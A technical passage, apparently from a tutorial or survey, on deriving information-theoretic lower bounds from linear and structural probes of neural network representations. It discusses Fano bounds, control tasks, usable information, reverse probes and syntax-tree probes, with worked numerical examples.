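An error is either 0 or 1, but a log loss has no maximum. Suppose a probe assigns the true label a probability of zero on one item in a thousand. Its expected log loss is then infinite, so it yields no bound. But 67% of test sets with 400 items would contain no such item, and the average loss on them could be very low. Unless the loss is limited, no finite test set can rule out an infinite expected loss.

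The remedy is to put a floor under the probabilities before testing. The researcher can mix the probe's output with an even distribution:

q′(y|r) = 0.95 q(y|r) + 0.05/50.

Every label now has a probability of at least 0.001, so no loss can exceed 6.91 nats. The mixing raises the loss on any item by at most 0.05 nats, and it often lowers the average loss of an overconfident probe. It also provides the q_min that the theorem about accuracy requires.

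Hoeffding's inequality then applies after rescaling. If the losses lie in a range of width w, the margin is

w √(log 20/(2N)).

In the example with sure and unsure items, the smallest loss is 0.05 nats and the largest is 6.89. With 400 items, the margin is 0.42 nats, which lowers the bound from 2.30 to 1.88. The Fano bound with the exact binomial limit is higher, at 1.95, so using the probe's probabilities doesn't improve the result. With 1,600 items, the margin halves and the bound from the probabilities is 2.09 nats, slightly above the Fano bound of 2.04.

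With only 400 items, counting errors in groups works better. The researcher fixes a confidence threshold on validation data and counts errors separately for test items above and below it. If there are 10 errors in the 200 items above the threshold and 110 in the 200 below, the exact upper limits on the error rates, each with a 2.5% risk of being too low, are 0.090 and 0.620. The Fano bounds at these rates are 3.26 and 0.83 nats, which average 2.05. Averaging them requires the true share of items above the threshold, which the researcher can measure on as many unlabelled inputs as she likes.

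### The confusion table

A confusion table counts how often each true label occurs with each guess. Its mutual information, I(Y;Ŷ), reflects any pattern in the errors, so its true value is at least the Fano bound and at most I(Y;R). Zheng and Benjamini trace the method to a 1997 proposal by Alessandro Treves and report that it is widely used in brain decoding.

The problem is the plug-in bias described earlier. With 400 items, the standard formula gives a bias of about 3.0 nats for 50 labels, compared with 0.01 for four. The formula overestimates the bias for 50 labels, but the actual bias is still large. If the probe is right 70% of the time and its errors have no pattern, I(Y;Ŷ) is 2.13 nats, but the plug-in estimate from 400 items averages about 2.99. A researcher could easily mistake the extra 0.86 nats for structure in the errors.

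For a table with many labels, it is safer to learn the pattern of errors on validation data and test it on fresh items. Suppose the validation table shows that, for each guessed word, one similar word accounts for half the errors. The researcher then gives the guessed word a probability of 0.70, the similar word 0.15, and the other 48 words 0.15 in total. If the pattern holds in the population, the cross-entropy bound is 2.51 nats. Hoeffding's margin for 400 test items is 0.33, so she can claim 2.18 nats, more than any of the methods based on error counts gave. If the pattern was an accident of the validation data, the log loss on the test items will be higher, which makes the bound lower but still valid.

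### Keeping the whole score for a two-valued label

With two labels, a linear probe in effect computes an item's signed distance from the boundary between them, then uses only the sign to predict the label. VanderKraats and Banerjee's *A Finite-Sample, Distribution-Free, Probabilistic Lower Bound on Mutual Information* gives a bound that uses the distance itself. It assumes that the labels are equally likely and that each has n/2 test items.

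For each label, they plot the share of items whose score is below each possible value. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality says that, with probability at least γ, the true curve lies everywhere within

√(log[2/(1 − γ)]/n)

of the observed one. Their algorithm then searches all pairs of curves that fit inside these two bands and finds the pair with the least mutual information. The search is manageable because, between two fixed points, information is lowest when one label's density is a constant multiple of the other's. The result is a lower bound whatever the distribution of the scores.

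The band is exactly as wide as Hoeffding's margin for the error rate at a single threshold, so keeping the whole curve does not reduce confidence. In simulations with 2,000 to 1.2 million items, the bound was on average higher than one from thresholded scores. It also approaches the full information in the score as the sample grows, which a bound from a single threshold generally cannot do.

It is less attractive when the test set is small. With 200 items per label and 95% confidence overall, the band extends 0.10 on either side. Even if the scores separated the two labels perfectly, the bound would be only 0.36 nats out of a possible 0.69, while Fano's inequality with the exact binomial limit would give 0.65. For high-dimensional data, VanderKraats and Banerjee suggest using a classifier's internal score, as long as the classifier is trained on separate data. They know of no equally strong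 inequality for scores with more than one dimension.

### Using every item for both training and testing

When only a few hundred items are labelled, holding out a test set leaves few for training the probe. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov avoid the split in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They ask how short a message could convey the labels to somebody who already has the representations. In their online version, the sender divides the data into blocks and encodes the first block's labels using equal probabilities for all labels. A probe trained on that block predicts the second, a new probe trained on both predicts the third, and so on. The description length is the total log loss over all the blocks.

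Because each item is tested before any probe trains on it, the expected loss on each item is at least H(Y|R) if the items are independent. H(Y) minus the average loss is then, in expectation, a lower bound on I(Y;R).

Suppose there are 400 items in blocks of 25, 25, 50, 100 and 200, with average losses of 3.91, 3.6, 3.1, 2.5 and 2.0 nats. The overall average is 2.48, so the estimate is 1.43 nats. The last block alone would give 1.91. The estimate is lower because the overall average includes the losses of the early probes, which had little data to learn from. Voita and Titov want to include those losses, because a label that is easy to extract should need fewer examples and give a shorter description. As an estimate of I(Y;R) alone, the result is conservative. A confidence limit is still possible if the probabilities are kept above a fixed minimum, since a version of Hoeffding's inequality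 covers sequences in which each probe depends on earlier items.

### An estimate that can exceed the bounds

The Fano bound and the confusion table can't show more than log M nats, even if the representation carries more information about the wider population from which the labels came. Zheng and Benjamini try to overcome this limit for experiments that draw k stimuli at random, such as photographs, and use a classifier to identify which one a person was looking at.

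Imagine that the correct stimulus gets a score from a normal distribution with mean c, and each of the other k − 1 gets a score from one with mean zero, all with variance 1. Let π_k(c) be the probability that the correct stimulus does not get the highest score:

π_k(c) = 1 − ∫ φ(z − c) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. They prove that, under certain conditions, the average error of the best classifier approaches π_k(√(2I)) as the number of dimensions grows. To estimate the information, one finds the c that matches the measured error rate and computes c²/2.

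This is an estimate rather than a bound because it depends on three conditions. The stimuli must be random draws from a population. The information must be spread thinly over many nearly independent dimensions, so that the comparisons between stimuli are approximately normally distributed. The classifier must also be close to the best possible one, which nobody can verify in practice.

In the running example, an error rate of 0.30 with k = 50 gives c = 2.81 and an estimate of about 3.95 nats, which exceeds the maximum of 3.91 nats for a fixed list of 50 labels. Zheng and Benjamini say that the sampling assumption is usually wrong for predefined classes, such as three species of iris.

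The method can work well where its assumptions hold. In a simulation with 20 stimuli in ten dimensions, the Fano and confusion-table estimates levelled off near log 20 = 3.00 nats, while the new estimate followed the true value up to nearly 4 nats, though it was somewhat too high at the end. In another simulation, with three dimensions, the new estimate was ineffective. The paper recommends repeating the estimate on subsets of k stimuli and distrusting it if it rises or falls steadily with k.

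### Which bound for which data

| Data | Suitable method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Many labels, a few hundred test items | Fano bound with an exact binomial limit | Ignores varying confidence and patterns of error |
| The same, plus validation data that show clear groups or common confusions | Fano bound per group, or a cross-entropy bound with a few fixed probabilities | Fix the groups and probabilities before testing |
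| Well over a thousand test items and a recalibrated probe | Cross-entropy bound with a floor under the probabilities | One overconfident region can ruin the average |
| About four labels, a few hundred test items | Information in the confusion table | Small bias, but it still needs a confidence limit |
| Two labels, thousands of test items | VanderKraats and Banerjee's bound on the score | Wide bands in small samples |
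| Too few labelled items for a separate test set | Online description length | Includes the cost of learning |
| Labels drawn at random from a large population | Zheng and Benjamini's estimate | No guarantee in either direction |

The researcher should choose the method before seeing the test results. If she instead computes two bounds on the same items and reports the higher one, she must split the permitted 5% risk equally between them. In the running example, this lowers the Fano bound with the exact binomial limit from 1.95 to 1.91 nats, a small loss if the other bound might be 2.18 nats.

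## What a linear probe's result does and does not show

The bounds so far hold for any probe, so a linear probe that predicts the labels of new items well shows that the representation contains information about those labels. We can't conclude anything about I(Y;R) from a linear probe that fails, because the information may be there in a form that no linear function can extract.

The standard example is the exclusive-or. Suppose R has two coordinates, a and b, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The coordinates determine the label, so I(Y;R) is the full 0.69 nats (1 bit). A linear probe gives each input a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c, and whatever the weights,

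s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0).

The probe needs to give low scores to the two inputs on the left, which have label 0, and high scores to the two on the right, which have label 1. The best compromise for the log loss sets both weights to zero and gives each label a probability of ½. The loss is then 0.69 nats, so the cross-entropy bound is zero even with unlimited data.

A straight line can still separate one of the four inputs from the other three. This gives an accuracy of 75% and a Fano bound of 0.13 nats, but a probe trained on the log loss will not converge to such a line. A probe with one hidden layer recovers the label exactly, because the label equals a + b − 2ab and a hidden unit can compute the product ab as max(0, a + b − 1).

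Researchers use linear probes, even though nonlinear ones can extract more information, because they worry about what the probe itself contributes. They have argued about this since 2019.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe reveals linguistic structure in the representation or has merely learned the task from its training labels. To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, they also trained probes on a control task with arbitrary labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying the word from its vector and memorizing the word's tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control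 task.

They tested the idea on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, using English newspaper text and 45 tags. In a harder task, the probe had to find the word on which a given word depends grammatically. The control version of this task gave each word one of three fixed rules, such as "attach to the last word in the sentence". For pairs of words, the bilinear probe in the table is the counterpart of a linear probe.

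| Task and probe | Accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech, far fewer hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, the large probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one but much better at memorizing arbitrary tags. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommend linear or tightly constrained probes. Dropout, the most popular constraint, hardly helped the nonlinear probes, while small hidden layers and penalties on large weights did. The most accurate probes for dependency edges were still nonlinear, and Hewitt and Liang concede that such probes may sometimes be desirable.

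Selectivity also changed how they interpreted a comparison of layers. A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 against 26.0. They suggest that the first layer makes the word easier to identify, which helps with tagging, and that its higher accuracy may have little to do with grammar. On an untrained recurrent network built on top of ELMo's word vectors, the probe reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6.

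Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a standard check, but they describe them only as random labels assigned to inputs. This leaves out that a word keeps the same random tag in the training and test data, which is why the control task tests memorization. If every item received its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new items, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance.

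The representation carries information about the control labels, because once the researcher has drawn the tag for each word, any vector that identifies the word also identifies its tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model itself. The probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. By selectivity, it would have ranked worst of the probes compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption behind selectivity that control accuracy comes from the probe alone.

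### Should the probe be as strong as possible?

Pimentel and colleagues argue that the aim of probing is to estimate I(Y;R), so one should always use the probe with the lowest loss, however complex, because it gives the tightest lower bound. They reject the distinction between a representation that encodes the structure and a probe that learns the task, because a probe can learn to predict the labels of new examples only if the information is in the representation.

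They also object to the control task. Its best possible solution is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorizing, even though learning a language involves much memorizing. In real tagging, unlike in the control task, a word's tag can also depend on the sentence, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb.

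For a lower bound on I(Y;R), they are right. The last row of the table has negative selectivity, but its 92.3% can be used in Fano's inequality like any other held-out accuracy. The choice hardly matters for parts of speech, since the bounds from 97.2% and 97.3% differ by less than 0.01 nats. Selectivity matters when the researcher wants to claim more than the bound, for instance that the network has organized its activations by part of speech.

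In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which strip something from the representation. Theirs keeps only the identity of the word and discards its context. The gain is the information that this removes:

gain = I(Y;R) − I(Y;c(R)) = I(Y;R | c(R)),

where c(R) is the stripped version. They estimated it for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, choosing the best of 50 probes for each estimate. The baseline was fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector learned from a large collection of text.

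For parts of speech, BERT's vectors gave a higher estimate than the word vectors in only five of the eleven languages: Czech, English, Korean, Marathi and Urdu. The largest gain was 0.19 nats in Korean, or 8.8% of the tag entropy, and the English gain was 0.11 nats (4.4%). For dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, BERT's vectors gave a higher estimate in every language, but by at most 12% of the label entropy (0.38 nats, in English). Most of the information a probe can extract about these labels apparently comes from the identity of the words.

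The small gains may not be reliable, however. In the other six languages, the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative, down to −0.09 nats in Turkish, but a true gain can't be negative because c(R) is computed from R. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the way the gain is estimated, as one probe's log loss minus another's. Each loss is too high by an unknown amount, so their difference is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true gain.

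A second baseline in their table indicates roughly how large these errors are. It represents each word by an arbitrary code, whose meaning the probe has to learn from the training data. Both baselines identify the word, so they should carry nearly the same information about its tag. But the loss was higher with the arbitrary codes, by 0.17 nats in English and 0.45 in Turkish. Probe errors this large could easily hide a gain of 0.1 nats or create a false one. In Marathi, where the test set has 412 words, sampling error alone makes a gain of that size doubtful.

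Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, compared selectivity with this gain. They measured selectivity in log loss and wrote each loss as an entropy, minus the information, plus the probe's error D (the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of its probabilities from the true ones). Let C be the control label. The control loss minus the real loss is then

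[H(C) − I(C;R) + D_C] − [H(Y) − I(Y;R) + D_Y].

The control label C is assumed to be independent of the representation R, so I(C;R) is zero. If C and Y also have equal entropy, the difference is I(Y;R) + D_C − D_Y, which differs from I(Y;R) by an error of D_C − D_Y. The estimated gain has an error of the same form, with the baseline probe's D in place of D_C. Neither error can be measured. If the researcher uses the same settings for both tasks, both criteria can also rise because the probe does badly on the control.

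The independence assumption does not hold for control tasks that give a word the same tag every time it appears. No probe could reach 92.8% accuracy on labels that were independent of R. When the word determines the control label, I(C;R) is close to H(C), so the difference in losses underestimates I(Y;R) by nearly H(C). This error is the same for every probe on a given representation, so it does not affect their ranking, but it means that selectivity cannot be interpreted as an amount of information.

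Zhu and Rudzicz also ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria and report that the rankings "highly agree". The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 is perfect agreement. They consider these values good because the accuracy and log-loss versions of the same criterion agree no better. The more natural conclusion is that all of these rankings are noisy. The experiment therefore adds little support for the close relation between the two criteria, which rests on the algebra.

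### If the network loses nothing

The other argument by Pimentel and colleagues is more radical. They consider it almost certain that a network gives every sentence a different representation and therefore preserves all the information in its input. There are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible vectors, so the probability that two sentences share a vector should be zero. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) defends a similar claim for language models that read from left to right. An earlier proof covered only networks with random weights, and only the hidden states of all positions taken together.

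The claim fails at some places in a network. At the embedding layer, the vector depends on only one token. In a model that processes text from left to right, the vector at a given position in any layer cannot depend on later words. The argument applies to a vector that the whole input can influence.

Computers also store activations with limited precision, which Pimentel and colleagues set aside. A vector of 2,000 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2^32,000 possible values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each added token multiplies the number of possible prompts by about 2^15.6, so beyond about 2,050 tokens there are more possible prompts than vectors, and some prompts must share a vector. Possible 20-word sentences are far fewer than possible vectors, so two of them probably very rarely share exactly the same one. But two vectors may differ only in their last digits, and then a little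 noise or rounding in a later step would erase the difference.

Where the argument does hold and the input determines the label, I(Y;R) equals H(Y), which is 3.91 nats in the running example. It would be the same for a network with random weights, so it would not measure what the network learned in training. The researcher's guaranteed lower bound of 1.95 nats would still be correct, but she would already know the exact value without training a probe.

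This undercuts the advice to use the strongest probe. As Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, a perfect probe would measure how much a sentence determines about its words' tags, which is a fact about the language. The remaining question is how easily a probe can extract the information. They offered no measure of this but urged others to develop one, and mentioned a proposal from the same year as a possible candidate.

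### Usable information

That proposal is by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They fix a family V of allowed probes, such as all linear ones, and ask how far the best member of the family can reduce the expected log loss. Write f(y|r) for the probability that a probe f assigns to label y. Then

H_V(Y|R) = the lowest value of E[−log f(Y|R)] over all f in V,

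I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R).

H_V(Y) is the lowest expected loss that probes in the family V can reach or approach without any input. V must allow a probe to ignore its input, so that the usable information I_V is never negative. If V contains every possible function, I_V is the ordinary mutual information.

A linear probe with adjustable offsets can reproduce the label frequencies without looking at R, so for this family H_V(Y) equals H(Y). For any one linear probe it follows that

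H(Y) − (its expected log loss) ≤ I_V(R→Y) ≤ I(Y;R).

The cross-entropy bound of a linear probe is therefore also a lower bound on linearly usable information, I_V, which is a stronger statement than the bound on I(Y;R). In the exclusive-or example, I_V is zero and I(Y;R) is 0.69 nats. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same contrast for any label that a representation encodes highly nonlinearly.

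Computation can increase usable information, but by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information. If a later layer adds the product ab as a third coordinate, a linear probe can predict the exclusive-or perfectly, and I_V rises from zero to 0.69 nats although I(Y;R) stays the same. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power can predict as much from it as from the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing until it is decrypted. Deep networks do something similar when they turn pixels into features that a linear classifier can use.

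In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to language model training. An arithmetic question determines its answer, so training can't add Shannon information about the answer, but it can make the answer easier to compute. Two checkpoints of the open model OLMo both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Mao and colleagues consider it unresolved what a probe reveals, because a supervised probe always receives the answers during its training.

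Usable information also gives a failed probe some meaning, if the researcher can show that no other member of the family would have done much better. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers errors in both directions. Let Î_V be the value computed from N items, using the members of V that fit those items best, and suppose that all log probabilities lie between −B and B. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

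|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4 𝓡_N + 2B √(2 log(1/δ)/N).

𝓡_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log probabilities, which measures how well the family can match random signs attached to N items. For many families it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For linear regression with bounded weights and vector lengths, the guarantee does not depend on the number of coordinates.

The constants are too large for small samples. If probabilities are floored at 0.001, B is 6.91. With 400 items and 95% confidence, the second term is then 1.88 nats, about half of the 3.91 nats available, and reducing it to 0.1 nats would take about 141,000 items. A separate test set gives a much tighter lower bound, since Hoeffding's margin for the log loss was 0.42 nats.

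The training loss gives an informal upper estimate of I_V. On average, the probe that best fits a sample has a lower loss on that sample than any fixed probe has in the population, so H(Y) minus the training loss tends to overstate I_V, while H(Y) minus the test loss understates it. Suppose that H(Y) is about 3.9 nats and that a linear probe trained to convergence on 20,000 items has a training loss of 1.9 nats and a test loss of 2.1. The linearly usable information is then probably between about 1.8 and 2.0 nats. This check doesn't require a second kind of probe, but it fails when the probe can fit its training items perfectly.

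The result depends on the choice of V. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* suggests choosing V so that the probe has the same form as the network component that reads the representation. The last layer of a language model applies a linear map and a softmax, so the matching probe is linear. Earlier layers may call for a different kind of probe. To predict a sentence's syntax tree, the paper uses a probe built like an attention head, the part of a transformer that combines vectors from different positions. On BERT's best layer, this probe extracted 28.0 bits (19.4 nats), while a deep network extracted 31.2 bits (21.6 nats). The attention-like probe extracted far less from an untrained network.

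The resulting 90% is only as accurate as the deep network's estimate, and would be too high if that probe had missed some information. The principle is still the most convincing way to choose the family V, because it ties V to something the network can do. It concerns what a component could extract, not whether the network uses the information. Voita and Titov's online description length, from the previous section, measures ease of extraction differently, by also taking into account how many examples a probe needs.

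### How a linear probe memorizes

People often treat linear probes as too simple to memorize much. In high dimensions this is wrong. Take 800 training vectors with 2,048 coordinates each, and suppose that they are in general position, which here means that no vector is a weighted combination of the others with weights that sum to one (some weights may be negative). Give each vector an arbitrary label, +1 or −1. A linear probe fits all of them if it solves

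w·r_i + b = y_i for i = 1, …, 800.

These are 800 equations in 2,049 unknowns, the 2,048 weights and the offset. When the points are in general position, the equations never conflict, so a solution exists for each of the 2^800 possible binary labellings. With 50 labels, the researcher solves one such system per label and again gets a perfect fit.

A linear probe can fit many arbitrary labellings even when there are more items than coordinates. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a linear boundary can separate half of all possible labellings when the number of points is twice the number of adjustable parameters, which is 4,098 points here. A perfect linear fit to a few thousand training items is therefore no evidence that the representation encodes the label linearly.

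Held-out data deals with this kind of memorization, however many labellings the probe could have fitted.

Accuracy on held-out data does not show which property the probe has picked up, because most words in a test set also occur in the training set. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector for "walk" to the tag "verb". It gets new sentences right without using any information about the word's role in them. Hewitt and Liang measured their 92.8% on sentences outside the training data, so splitting the data by sentence does not prevent a probe from memorizing a label for each word.

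The information bound is still correct here, because the representation does predict a new token's label under the tags the researcher drew. This does not show that the representation encodes grammar. To test for more than memorized words, she can split the data by word, so that no test word occurs in training. Accuracy on the control task then falls to chance, and whatever accuracy remains on the real task must come from features that different words share. The new test set comes from a different population, one of unfamiliar words, so H(Y) must be the label entropy for that population.

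Other surface features, such as position, cause the same problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would help when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper used two controls. One gave all states at the same position a single random label, to measure how well a probe could exploit position. The other shuffled the true labels among states at the same position, which preserves any link between position and label but removes any other link between state and label.

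All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average difference was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes must therefore have used information beyond position, although these scores do not convert directly into nats.

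Fano's inequality can provide a value in nats if the researcher knows how uncertain the label is once the surface feature, S, is known. Seeing S as well as R can't increase the uncertainty about the label, so

I(Y;R|S) ≥ H(Y|S) − h(ε) − ε log(M − 1).

If the prompt template S in the running example reveals which half of the 50 labels is possible, H(Y|S) is log 25 = 3.22 nats, and the guaranteed information beyond the template is 1.95 − 0.69 = 1.26 nats. The loss of a probe that sees only S can't replace H(Y|S), because it overstates H(Y|S) and would make the bound too high. It is better to use every label equally often with every template, which removes the problem in advance by making H(Y|S) equal to H(Y). But this works only for surface features that the researcher has thought of.

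### Whether a linear readout means a linear representation

Even with good data and no confounds, a linear probe's success is weaker evidence about the network than it seems. The simplest comparison is with an untrained network. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen2.5-7B for the answers to reasoning problems, using a nearly linear probe that also makes small changes to the word embeddings. They report that the same probe on a network with random weights does about as well as always guessing the most common answer, and conclude that the probe does not solve the tasks itself. Their table supports this for most tasks, but on the two easier levels of a multiple-choice deduction task, the random network reached 55% and 57%, where guessing gives 25%. The trained network reached 100%, so training matters, but more than a third of the trained network's lead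 over guessing was possible without training.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why linear probes do so well on random networks. Each unit in a random network computes an arbitrary nonlinear function of the input. With enough units, a weighted sum of these functions can approximate almost any smooth function, including the property the researcher is looking for, and a linear probe finds the right weights. The probe's success therefore doesn't show whether the property accounts for the main directions in which the activations vary or is one of countless functions that a probe can read off from a rich set of features.

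Their test for telling these apart uses a reverse probe. An ordinary probe predicts the properties z from the activations, while the reverse probe predicts the activations from z with a linear map. Its score, the reverse R², is the share of the activations' total variance that the map explains. The score is close to 1 when z dominates the representation and close to zero when z makes up only a small part of it, even if the ordinary probe predicts z perfectly.

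The first test was a simulation in which the network received two properties only through 256 random waves. In random networks with more than about 100 units, the ordinary probe's R² was near 1, but the reverse R² levelled off at about 0.2. At a width of 1,024, networks trained to output the two properties also had an ordinary R² of 1. Their reverse R² was 0.78, or 0.99 if the training penalized large weights. Reading a property from a direction with little variance requires large weights, so training with the penalty increases the variance along that direction. The ordinary probe therefore couldn't distinguish these three kinds of network, although their geometry clearly differed.

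The test on a real model used DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without labels, and 10,000 computer-drawn scenes in each of two styles. The 12 properties were the coordinates of four people and two animals. The table gives results for one size of the model, averaged over the two styles except in the last row, which is for one style.

| Measure | Trained DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
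| Ordinary probe, R² | 0.88 | 0.33 (0.66 with a tuned penalty) |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its maximum | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The last row adjusts for the fact that 12 properties can explain at most 12 directions of variance. In the style used, the 12 largest directions of the trained model contained 61% of the variance, so the reverse R² could not exceed 0.61. The trained model lies between the two extremes by this measure. Training gave the positions a much larger share of the variance in the activations than they had in a random network, but most of the variance is still about something else. On photographs of faces with annotated attributes, trained models reached 0.28 to 0.36 of the maximum and random ones reached 0.07 to 0.11.

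They also trained the probe on scenes in one style and tested it on scenes in the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. The directions the probe found were therefore partly specific to a style, which a held-out set from the same style would not have revealed.

The reverse test also has problems. On two standard sets of artificial images, ordinary probes predicted the properties better from the trained model than from the random one, but the trained model had a lower reverse R². The random networks' activations for these images varied in very few directions, which pushes the maximum reverse R² close to 1. For two of the six combinations of model and image set, the result also depended on how Kutluozen and colleagues coded the properties as numbers. They tested only vision models and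 point out that the test gives low scores to properties that a network encodes faithfully along a curve or in directions with little variance.

A low reverse score also does not weaken a bound on I(Y;R). If one coordinate of R equals the label and 1,999 unrelated coordinates have the same variance, the ordinary probe predicts the label perfectly, but the reverse R² is 1/2,000. Multiplying the first coordinate by 100 raises the reverse R² to 0.83 without changing the mutual information or what a linear probe can extract. The reverse score depends on the geometry of the activations, so it is relevant to a claim that the network organizes its activations around the label.

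In the running example, the reverse probe predicts each vector from one of 50 labels, and its best prediction is the average vector for that label. With 400 items, each average includes only 8 vectors. Scoring the probe on the same items used to compute the averages would give about 49/399 = 0.12 from pure noise, which is close to the 0.18 of a trained DINOv3. The reverse probe therefore needs held-out data as much as the ordinary one does.

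## Structural probes and information about syntax trees

The probes in the previous sections predicted one label per item, such as a word's part of speech. Here the label T is much bigger: it is the sentence's whole syntax tree. The representation R is the sequence of word vectors for the sentence. In a dependency tree, every word except the root (usually the main verb) attaches to one other word, called its head.

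### How a structural probe works

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the best-known way to look for such trees in a network's activations. The method starts from the distance between two words in a tree, which is the number of edges on the path between them. Hewitt's online explanation, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one edge away from "was", while "store" is four edges away from "was" despite being next to it in the sentence. The distances determine the tree except for the directions of its edges, because two words share an edge exactly when their distance is 1.

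The probe is a single matrix B. It multiplies every word vector by B and predicts that the tree distance between words i and j is the squared distance between the results:

d_B(i,j)² = ‖B(r_i − r_j)‖².

Training adjusts B to bring these predictions close to the true distances d_T(i,j) in hand-annotated sentences. For a sentence of n words, the loss is

(1/n²) Σ |d_T(i,j) − d_B(i,j)²|, summed over all pairs of words.

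Dividing by n² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating the training.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better, but there is also a geometric reason to square it. If each edge of a tree gets its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, each word can be placed by taking one unit step in the direction of every edge between the root and that word. The positions of two words then differ by one step for each edge on the path between them, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared distance is the number of those edges. Unsquared distances can't always equal the number of edges. If a head has three dependents, each dependent would have to be one unit from the head and two units from the other dependents. The head would then be the midpoint of all three pairs of dependents, which is impossible for three distinct points.

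The researcher turns the predicted distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm finds it by starting from one word and repeatedly adding the closest unconnected word. Hewitt and Manning report the share of edges that match the annotated tree, ignoring edge direction and punctuation. They also report the rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words.

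They tested the probe on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank.

| Representation | Correct edges (%) | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None: each word joined to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| The same, passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
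| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

The fairest baseline is the untrained recurrent layer with the same capacity as ELMo's first layer. It reached 59.8%, compared with 77.0% for the trained layer, and its trees were mostly small variations on the chain of neighbouring words. The probe therefore could not learn to parse from just any vectors that mix a word with its context. Hewitt and Manning also found that using B to map the 1,024 coordinates of BERT-large to more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain in correct edges.

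A second probe of the same kind predicts a word's depth (its number of edges from the root) from the squared length of its transformed vector. It identified the root in 89.4% of sentences using layer 15 of BERT-large, and in 54.3% using ELMo's vectors without context, so much of this success is possible from the words alone.

### Why Fano's inequality fails on whole trees

The obvious way to convert these scores into amounts of information is to treat each possible tree as one label and count a guess as correct only if the entire tree is right. If each of the nine edges in a ten-word sentence were right with probability 82.5%, independently of the others, the whole tree would be right about 18% of the time.

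Suppose a probe gets 20% of ten-word trees exactly right. By Cayley's formula, n words can form n^(n−2) undirected trees, so here M is 10^8 and log M is 18.42 nats (26.6 bits). If all of these trees were equally likely, the Fano bound would be

18.42 − 0.50 − 0.80 × 18.42 = 3.18 nats (4.6 bits).

But real trees are far from equally likely, since most edges join words that are close together. If the true entropy of the trees were 10.40 nats (15 bits), the bound would be

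10.40 − 0.50 − 14.74 = −4.84 nats (−7.0 bits),

which is empty. As with uneven labels, the term ε log(M − 1) causes the problem, because after a wrong guess it allows for 18.42 nats of uncertainty about a tree that had only 10.40 nats to begin with.

If the annotation rules guarantee that no edges cross when drawn above the sentence, only 246,675 trees are possible for ten words. This smaller set raises the bound to −0.04 nats, which is still slightly too low to be useful.

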